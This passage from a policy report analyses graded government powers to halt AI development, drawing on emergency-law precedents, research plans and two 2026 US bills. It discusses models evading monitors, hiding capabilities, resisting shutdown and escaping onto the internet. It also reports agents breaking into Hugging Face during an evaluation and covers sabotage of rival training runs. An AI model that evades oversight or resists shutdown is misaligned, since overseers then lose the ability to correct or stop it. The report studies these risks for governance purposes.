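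Even so, countries keep adding emergency powers. About 70 percent had emergency clauses in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War and about 90 percent by 2000, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, a paper by Voigt. Over time, the clauses also listed more kinds of events. None of this research shows how a power to halt AI training would perform, but it gives lawmakers little reason to assume that more powers will protect people better.

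### Britain's strict law and its easier alternatives

Britain has a much stricter law. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Ministers may make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act. Parliament can change or cancel them. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers may then make new ones.

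This is close to a model set of checks, but no government had used the powers by April 2020, according to the Bennett School (2020), a policy institute at Cambridge. Governments had used the previous law, passed in 1920, twelve times, most recently in 1974. Ministers did not use the 2004 Act for Covid-19 either, although a pandemic seems to be the kind of emergency it was written for.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told members in March 2020 that the Act would not have worked. The UK Police Law Blog quotes him as saying that the problem did not count as an emergency because the government had known about it early enough to pass a new law. The blog doubted this argument, since the Act covers emergencies that are about to happen, and the test is whether existing law is good enough, not whether Parliament has time to pass another.

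Civil Service World's *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* suggests that ministers disliked the scrutiny. The legal scholars Andrew Blick and Clive Walker, summarized by History & Policy (2020), similarly argued that the government avoided the Act's safeguards and put much weaker ones in the new Coronavirus Act, such as a report from ministers every two months. Many other restrictions rested on a public health law from 1984. A UK Parliament committee later complained that most of the new rules came in as secondary legislation, often without Parliament's prior approval. It said that legislatures lend emergency powers to the executive rather than grant them.

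A more favorable explanation is that ordinary law was enough. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* notes that official guidance reserves the 2004 Act for the worst emergencies, such as an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and then only as a last resort. That may well explain why the Act went unused before 2020, but during the pandemic ministers did need extraordinary powers, and they got them through laws with less oversight.

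For AI, this means a strict check on one level of intervention may achieve little if another law lets officials take the same step more easily. Lawmakers could make the AI statute the only legal basis for halting a training run. That would protect companies from improvised orders but would be dangerous if the statute's trigger didn't cover a real threat. A safer version would let officials use other laws in unforeseen cases but apply the same time limits and review to any halt, whichever law they used.

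### Why alert levels stay raised

Public alert levels can be hard to lower even though they usually carry few legal powers of their own. One example is the US terrorism scale, which the government introduced in March 2002 with five colors, from green for low risk through blue, yellow and orange to red for severe. The national level started at yellow. Officials raised it to orange five times in the next two years and returned it to yellow each time, but they never lowered it to blue or green before the scale ended in 2011. They used red only once, for flights from Britain in August 2006, after police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. At the same time, they raised the level for air travel in general to orange and kept it there for more than four years.

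An official who lowered the level would have taken the blame for any attack that followed, but he risked almost nothing by leaving it at yellow. The scale also had no published test for when blue was justified. As a result, yellow became the normal level and gave the public very little information. An AI scale could easily get stuck in the same way, because capable models will always present some danger and no official will want to declare them safe.

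In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its color-coded threat levels with alerts about particular threats. An alert is "elevated" if the threat is credible and "imminent" if it is also specific and impending. Each alert expires automatically on a set date, but the department may extend it if it has new information or the threat changes. Because there is no permanent level, nobody has to take responsibility for lowering one.

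This solved one problem, but the conditions for an alert were so demanding that the department issued none in the first four years, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. In December 2015 it added a milder bulletin for general trends. Bulletins also have end dates, which make officials reconsider a warning but don't force them to drop it. For years the department mostly replaced each expiring bulletin with another.

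By contrast, the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one alert level. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an event is extraordinary, could spread between countries and may need a coordinated response. Experts sometimes hesitate when the only choices are a full emergency or no declaration. When a WHO committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided and did not recommend a declaration. They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. The director-general declared the emergency a week later.

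Governments eventually added a level above the existing one. Under amendments that took effect in September 2025, the director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and requires stronger international action. The United States rejected the amendments. The new level may help governments recognize the worst outbreaks, but it does not help a divided committee that wants to give an early warning. An AI scale would probably need its extra steps at the lower end, where the evidence is weakest and a false alarm does the least harm.

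WHO has done better at lowering its alert level. Its formal recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, so experts meet regularly to consider whether the emergency should continue. The polio emergency declared in 2014 still lasted more than a decade. But WHO ended its mpox emergency in May 2023, declared another in August 2024 when a new strain spread, and ended that one in September 2025. Officials may be more willing to lower a level if they know they can raise it again quickly.

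## Plans and exercises from AI governance researchers

Governments have never tried most of the measures on an AI escalation ladder, so much of the thinking about them comes from researchers' plans. Some of these plans are predictions of what a government will do, and others are recommendations. They differ on how much power officials should have, when they should get it and who could stop them from misusing it.

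### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predict that the US government will take control of AI developers gradually, adding controls as its security worries grow and taking full ownership only as a last resort. They call this soft nationalization and stress that they are not recommending it. They list thirteen sets of controls, most of which range from mild to severe.

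| What the government controls | Mild | Intermediate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The company discloses its major customers | Officials approve significant contracts | A government agency becomes the only distributor |
| Computing power | Companies report the chips they hold | Officials cap the computing any one project may use | The state takes over major computing clusters |
| Management | Government advisers join the leadership | Government appointees vote on the board | Officials approve or appoint executives |
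| Staff | Key researchers need security clearances | Researchers face limits on foreign travel | The state employs researchers, by conscription in the extreme case |
| Ownership | The state buys a 10 to 25 percent stake | A "golden share" lets it veto major decisions | The state buys the whole company |

A government could thus control most of what a developer does without owning it. Cheng and Katzke doubt that it would want full ownership, partly because the parent companies of several AI developers were each worth over $1 trillion and had built their businesses around AI. Policymakers might also fear that ending competition would make the United States lose its lead. But these are mostly drawbacks that a government might accept if it feared a catastrophe. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in 2035, the government does nationalize a company, though it is a biotech startup and so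 would be far easier to buy than Google. The startup finds that its AI tool can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, so the government buys out the shareholders, takes over the staff and bans similar research elsewhere.

The list is incomplete as a guide to escalation. Cheng and Katzke don't specify what would trigger each step or how to reverse it, and they leave the question of checks and balances to later research. Their labels can also mislead. In a scenario they rate as "low" government control, officials forbid leading researchers to work for foreign organizations or travel to certain countries. Those restrictions are mild for the companies but severe for the researchers, so a scale based only on effects on companies can hide a serious loss of liberty.

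GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* is narrower, reviewing the powers that US law already provides and how plausibly each could apply to AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the subject less hypothetical in early 2026. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute drew public attention to the question of when a government would decide that an AI company was too important to stay in private hands.

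### Information now, stricter rules later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write good ones quickly. They think that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what risks it will bring. A competent agency takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear danger will be too late. Preparing would mainly cost public money, and they would spend almost without limit on it. They think even a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping would be worth funding.

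Winter and Bullock would start by requiring companies to report sensitive information to a federal office and publish the rest, and would then add independent audits. The reporting need not be a burden. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed but never completed, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, because a model can endanger the public without its developer breaking any law. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risk. To make up for the government's shortage of experts, they suggest a reserve corps from the private sector that officials could call on in an emergency.

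They also warn against writing a precise trigger into a statute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature, though it would also have had more discretion over whom to regulate.

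Winter and Bullock choose not to propose broader emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. They accept that some crises, including a loss of control over a powerful AI system, would call for fast executive action. But they think the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how easily the government can turn such powers against a company that has done nothing illegal.

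Their plan therefore protects better against abuse than against a sudden emergency. Officials might learn that a model had evaded its monitor and have no clear legal power to stop the training run. They would then have to stretch an old law or rush to pass a new one, and Britain's experience with the Coronavirus Act suggests that a rushed law may have weaker safeguards. A narrow power to order a short halt, with limits set in advance, would let officials act at less risk than a general emergency power.

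Critics may say that an agency with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that Congress and the White House can oversee the agency. Congress might restrain the agency, but White House oversight would not help if the president were behind the abuse.

### An off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. In MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) therefore want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could build it before agreeing on when to use it. Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others and rate the danger of each.

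| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, followed by a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project that races to build advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

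The ratings are the authors' judgments, and they depend heavily on MIRI's view that controlling advanced AI is very hard. A reader who thought control was easier would rate the second and third paths as less dangerous. But even supporters of an off switch see a medium risk that it ends in something like a permanent dictatorship.

The halt would have up to three stages. Governments would first contain any emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last decades. The United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate if it had a large enough lead. If its lead were small, China would have to pause too.

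The off switch has yet to be worked out in detail. Barnett and Scher ask who should control it, whether a US president could already halt domestic development, and how many false alarms would be acceptable to avoid a missed danger. They would end the moratorium only when researchers had good reason to believe development could resume without a catastrophe. Like other orders that require proof of safety, the moratorium might never end, so regular votes on renewal, as in Ackerman's plan, would matter even more than in a short emergency.

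### Brakes inside a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already brought the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, into a single project under its control. She proposes seven safety features for this project, without saying whether the government should centralize development. The features cover reports of dangerous capabilities, pauses, a board, audits, diplomacy, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

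Her rules for a pause are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a designated contact, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. While on duty, the contact would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the pause within an hour and, if the threat seemed credible, take it to the board and a senior official within several more hours. An employee could use this power for sabotage, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, which would limit the damage. The president could also order an immediate halt.

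The board would also have to approve each major stage of development, such as starting training or using a new model internally. The technical teams would have to show that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Without enough votes, development would stop, just as an emergency would lapse under Ackerman's plan. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two could block the next stage. This makes the board less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses anyway, because researchers do not yet know how to prove that a very advanced model is safe.

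A single project has the advantage that it can apply the same threshold for a pause to everyone, whereas a private developer may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it if it pauses. But the government would be supervising itself, and pressure from foreign rivals would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the board binding powers to make it more independent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could serve as a model for appointments. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

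These safeguards would probably work better against accidents than against abuse. The project would prepare a response to an attempted power grab from within, but Hastings-Woodhouse's report excludes the wider danger of concentrated power. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, so it would have no say if the president then used a safe model against political opponents.

| Plan | What the state could do | When | Who could stop it |
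|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Katzke | Anything from monitoring a company to buying it | As security concerns grow | Left to later research |
| Winter and Bullock | Gather information and test models, then regulate if necessary | Preparation now, stricter rules once the need is clear | Elected branches of government |
| Barnett and Scher | Halt dangerous AI development and use | Preparation now, a halt when there is enough political support | Not settled |
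| Hastings-Woodhouse | Develop the most advanced AI itself | After the government takes control | The board, with staff and the president able to order a pause |

### What a government loses by waiting

Preparation is urgent if a government can lose the ability to intervene. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, identifies fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

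| Development | Why it weakens control | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown sites | Inspectors cannot find them | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Each site may be too small to attract monitoring | With difficulty |
| Training becomes more efficient | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
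| Somebody publishes or steals the model | Outsiders can run it on their own machines | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions cost more and lose public support | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They can lobby against restrictions | Yes |

The end of a training run matters so much because creating a model takes far more hardware than using it. Training may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, usually in large data centers that officials can find, while the finished model can run on a few. The files of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that deleted a model in good faith could not prove it to a suspicious government.

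More efficient training makes large data centers less useful as a point of control. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 per year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the training time stays the same, it will take about 11,000 chips in two years at the lower estimate and about 28 at the higher one. Officials could still look for large sites in the first case, but in the second they would have to monitor clusters that a small company could afford.

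Staying on a low rung is therefore riskier than it looks, because the developer may finish a model that no later order can reliably contain while officials wait for a second report. Before deciding to wait, officials should ask which measures will still work when the report arrives. In the monitoring case, waiting a week does little harm if the developer has paused the run. But if the run is due to finish on Thursday, a short halt may be the only way to keep milder measures available.

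This does not mean a government should always start near the top of the ladder. *The Closing Window* itself recommends mostly preparatory steps, such as location trackers on new chips, reports on what models can do, research into monitoring, and talks with China. These steps would not stop development, but they would make a later halt feasible. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a halt to AI research, could support many of them.

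The argument is weaker as a guide to timing. Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. But if nobody can see the threshold, officials can claim at any time that it is close. Intervention can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock point out that regulations tend to persist, and that changing course later may be costly. So fear of losing options is a better reason for a short halt before a training run finishes than for a permanent ban on a vaguely defined kind of research.

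### How central control could help someone seize power

Some measures that make AI easier to restrain also concentrate power. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments keep chips easy to track by limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large providers. Those providers would then hold more of the hardware. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the research organization Forethought warned that central control of AI could let a small group seize power.

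A leader who wants to rule illegally has usually needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and enough refusals could stop him. If AI systems did most of this work, he would need far fewer supporters. A single national AI project would make it even easier for him to rule illegally, because no company or rival agency would have a comparable system to detect or resist him.

Letting a government stop AI projects is less likely to concentrate power than letting it own them. Nobody gains a stronger model if the halt applies to everyone, including the government, but a halt that exempts a state laboratory gives the state a monopoly. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a global ban may stockpile chips so that they can keep developing AI without monitoring. A domestic law should therefore apply the same halt to government projects and clear inspectors to enter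 military sites.

Leaving AI in private hands does not remove the danger either, since, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, a few powerful companies already train the leading models. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and should test for this before officials may use them. Such systems could make up for some of the human refusals that would be lost if AI replaced people. But whoever controlled the model might retrain it to obey, so governments would have to test later versions too.

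Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to government control more broadly. As Winter and Bullock describe his position, the government should only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They concede that overregulation can do great harm, citing rules that made nuclear power too expensive and arguably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But they reply that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that an unprepared government would probably regulate more harshly in a panic.

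That reply is a strong argument for reporting and testing, which cost little and improve later decisions, but a weaker one for a shutdown power, which even well-informed officials could misuse. However, Thierer's alternative depends on laws that mostly punish harm after it happens, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. His objection is a better reason to put tight limits on the severe measures than to exclude them.

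### Steps aimed at foreign projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a different kind of ladder, for use against AI projects in other countries. They argue that no great power will let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it, or let a rival risk losing control of such a system. Each will threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, they argue, and the threat will discourage both from starting them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

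The escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues begins with spying on a developer's staff and messages. Next is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model performs badly. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against these actions would be impractical, because building a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

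The usual domestic checks don't apply, because a foreign developer has no court to appeal to and no legislature that could vote to end the sabotage. The main restraint is fear of retaliation. To reduce the chance of war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries explain their escalation ladders in advance, place data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service.

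Covert sabotage fits awkwardly into this plan because each move on Kahn's ladder is a signal, while a good covert attack looks like a software fault. The victim may not realize it has been warned, or may blame a rival for a genuine fault and retaliate. The plan also requires each country to detect a rival's project and stop it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Winter and Bullock want to strengthen that security against foreign spies, so success with one plan would undermine the other.

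The proposal still matters for domestic policy because it gives a reason to avoid the highest rung. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a US "Manhattan Project" for AI to alarm China and invite an attack. Chinese officials might see the takeover of a leading company the same way, even if American officials meant it as a safety measure. A halt open to foreign inspection would probably look less threatening.

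### What an exercise can show

Researchers can test parts of these plans without waiting for a crisis. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials and respond to an invented emergency as it unfolds. A drill checks whether real staff can carry out one procedure, and a feasibility study examines whether a measure would work. Cheng and Katzke's scenarios describe a government's choices without having anyone make them, so they are not tests of any of these kinds. Cheng and Katzke do not claim that the events are likely.

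Drills can give the clearest results. Since 1959 the US government has had a system called CRITIC for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The State Department still practices with it, aiming to deliver messages in under ten minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for AI warnings. A drill could show whether a report of a model evading its monitor would reach the right official in time, but not whether the official would understand it or make a good decision.

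Feasibility studies can show that a step in a graded plan may not be possible in practice. *The Closing Window* recounts how RAND, a research organization, examined extreme ways to stop a dangerous AI system that had spread across the internet, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centers have shielding, and they would do enormous damage to everyone else. A plan that relied on stopping such a system after it escaped would therefore be unsafe, even if lawmakers had carefully divided the authority to order such measures.

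Tabletop exercises can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the legal power to enter a data center. Barnett and Scher suggest war games to work out what an off switch would require. But players cannot learn from a game how likely the emergency is, because its designers decided that it would happen. Players also risk nothing by ordering a halt, while a real official would have to face the company's lawyers, its customers and perhaps an angry president.

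An exercise in which the danger is always real can show whether teams miss dangers, but not whether they respond to false alarms. If every team orders a halt, the plan looks effective, but the teams might have ordered one whatever the evidence. A fairer test would give the same monitoring case to twenty teams. The model would be dangerous in ten games, and in the other ten a harmless software fault would explain the missing logs. If all ten teams in the first group and nine in the second halted training, the plan would have caught every danger but hardly helped officials tell a real one from a false alarm. Designers could also test for abuse by having the player in the president's role demand a halt against a company that had criticized him, and seeing whether anyone refused.

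## AI laws and bills that give governments graded powers

The statute behind an improper demand for a halt determines whether anyone could lawfully refuse it. The European Union's AI Act already gives officials graded powers over companies that make general-purpose models, and three American proposals would create new powers. In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a running system, and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its use. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most mental tasks. None of the three had become law by 1 December 2026.

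| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for severe measures | A "covered incident" has occurred | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None, since the pause comes first |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission | Congress, then a new Department of AI |
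| Measures, mild to severe | Incident reports, limits on users, shutdown | Reports, audits, outside verification, partial restriction, suspension | Information request, evaluation, risk reduction, restriction, recall | Pause on training and new releases, then a ban |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No fixed limit | Pause lasts until the department has staff and rules |
| Review | Secretary reconsiders, then a federal appeals court | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal courts after a final order | EU courts | Ordinary court challenges |
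| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, ten years in prison | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 20 years in prison, ten-year ban from the industry |
| Status | In a House committee | In House committees, under revision | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In House and Senate committees |

### Ordering a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act

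The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so officials could keep up as training becomes cheaper. But because of the revenue test, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a model and not yet sold access to it would fall outside the law, however dangerous the model was.

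Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the whole system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler controls, but could leave them out of the final rule. These controls include slowing the system, disabling one capability, and moving a service that depends on it, such as one at a hospital, to a backup or an earlier version.

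The power over accounts could be abused. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the product's terms of service. The bill is unclear on whether a company must suspend such an account when there is no emergency.

An emergency order has stricter requirements. The Secretary, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. A covered incident occurs when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also occurs when a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million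 in economic damage.

This trigger is sensitive to a model that misbehaves. A model hiding from a monitor would be enough, and officials would not have to show any increase in catastrophic risk, which California would require. But the trigger works badly for a model that does what its users ask. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order, because none of the listed events would have happened yet.

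The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, warn users as far as practicable, and preserve the model's activity records and files so that a court could still reverse a shutdown.

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, so a company that uses its full 48 hours could wait until a week after the order arrived for an outcome. The company can also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days.

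Reconsideration can correct an honest mistake quickly, but it offers little protection against abuse, because the company is appealing to the official who issued the order. The court is the main check, but the bill gives it no deadline. The order also has no end date or conditions for lifting it. A judge might find that a shutdown was justified in March, and the company would still have no clear way to show by June that the danger had passed. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report.

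The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but read literally, it would also cover a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency, when delay is most dangerous.

### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a news report posted by his office, Lieu presented the bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But the bill's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach probably drew attention to the bill without shaping its wording, which may be why the bill fits the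 breach so poorly.

The main problem is that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in one. Homeland Security would have the better argument, but a court might disagree because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

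The model was also unreleased. The bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, and Broadband Breakfast reads this as limiting the law to systems that companies offer to others. On a broader reading, a company that qualifies through its commercial products would be covered for its internal models too. OpenAI could also have argued that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and had merely chosen the wrong target.

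Officials might have won all these arguments, but they would have had to make them while the agents were still active. Lawmakers could fix the problem by explicitly covering unreleased models and by having the testing exception end as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test. They should keep some exception, because developers would have less reason to test whether a model will resist shutdown if each bad result could bring an emergency order.

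### The FRONTIER Act before an emergency

The FRONTIER Act has more steps below the emergency level. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on larger companies.

| Company | Test over the previous 36 months | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours |
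| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to respond, and the verifier then states whether the response is adequate. After an incident, officials can demand an extra assessment. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This helps with a weakness of self-reporting, because someone other than the company can warn officials. The company still chooses and presumably pays the verifier,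 so the bill relies on licensing rules to keep the verifier independent.

If a company rejects a correction and the danger is serious but not imminent, the bill gives officials no direct power to order the correction. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the company's own safety framework, but this helps only if the framework covers the problem. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers could build equally dangerous models using fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

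### Suspending development under the FRONTIER Act

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. Of the three American proposals, only this one would clearly let officials halt a model in training, so it could cover a developer whose unfinished model had evaded its monitor. The order could apply to everyone or to certain users, purposes or channels. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly altering the model.

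The bill's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk," is less strict than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending." Read literally, this means the risk has to be present, but the harm could be years away. This reading would help officials stop a training run before it produced a model nobody could contain, but it would also let a Secretary use an emergency power against a distant and disputed danger.

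The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. For an order served on 1 March, the longest timetable would be as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
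| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case after the hearing |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new written finding based on the facts at the time. This is stricter than the National Emergencies Act, which only requires a president to publish a notice to renew an emergency, but there is no limit on renewals and Congress never has to vote. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts are materially different. This rule would have stopped the Interior Department's second drilling ban if that ban had rested on the same evidence as the first.

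The rules for easing and lifting orders are the best part of the bill's design. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If part of an order is no longer needed to prevent an imminent risk, the Secretary must lift that part. The bill doesn't explicitly require the first order to be the least intrusive measure, but this duty should have a similar effect afterwards.

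Court review is the weakest part. The Secretary has to show the company the evidence and justify the order at a hearing, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses runs that hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company's claim that the order was retaliation for its public statements might not fit that exception. The company could lose six weeks of work before a judge heard the case, and if the Secretary let the order lapse without issuing a final one, it might never get a hearing in court. Judges tend to resist reading laws as shutting out constitutional claims, but a company should not have to depend on that.

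Congress could easily make the bill safer. It could let a judge hear the government's evidence in private within a few days, while the order stayed in force, and end the order if the evidence was plainly inadequate. It could also require different officials to find the danger and to order the suspension. As written, the bill only requires the Secretary to consult an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints, and the Secretary may ignore the advice.

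### Closing off other powers

During the pandemic, British ministers avoided using a strict emergency law by relying on others that were easier to use. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any such restriction ordered outside that section.

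The clause depends on the reason for the restriction, so officials might avoid it by giving a different reason. For example, they could restrict foreign access as an export control, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Because the clause covers orders that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, a company could argue that the stated reason was a pretext. It would need evidence of what officials were thinking.

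The two House bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act recognizes another law as a source of this power only if that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown by arguing that it was really based on an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer and two departments might then spend the first days of an emergency disputing which law applied.

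The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this ban is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, stays at the lowest level of intervention. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but gives the state no power to stop a model. If Congress blocked such laws, states would lose a source of information that could make more severe measures unnecessary.

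### The European sequence

Only the EU AI Act gives officials powers they can already use. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

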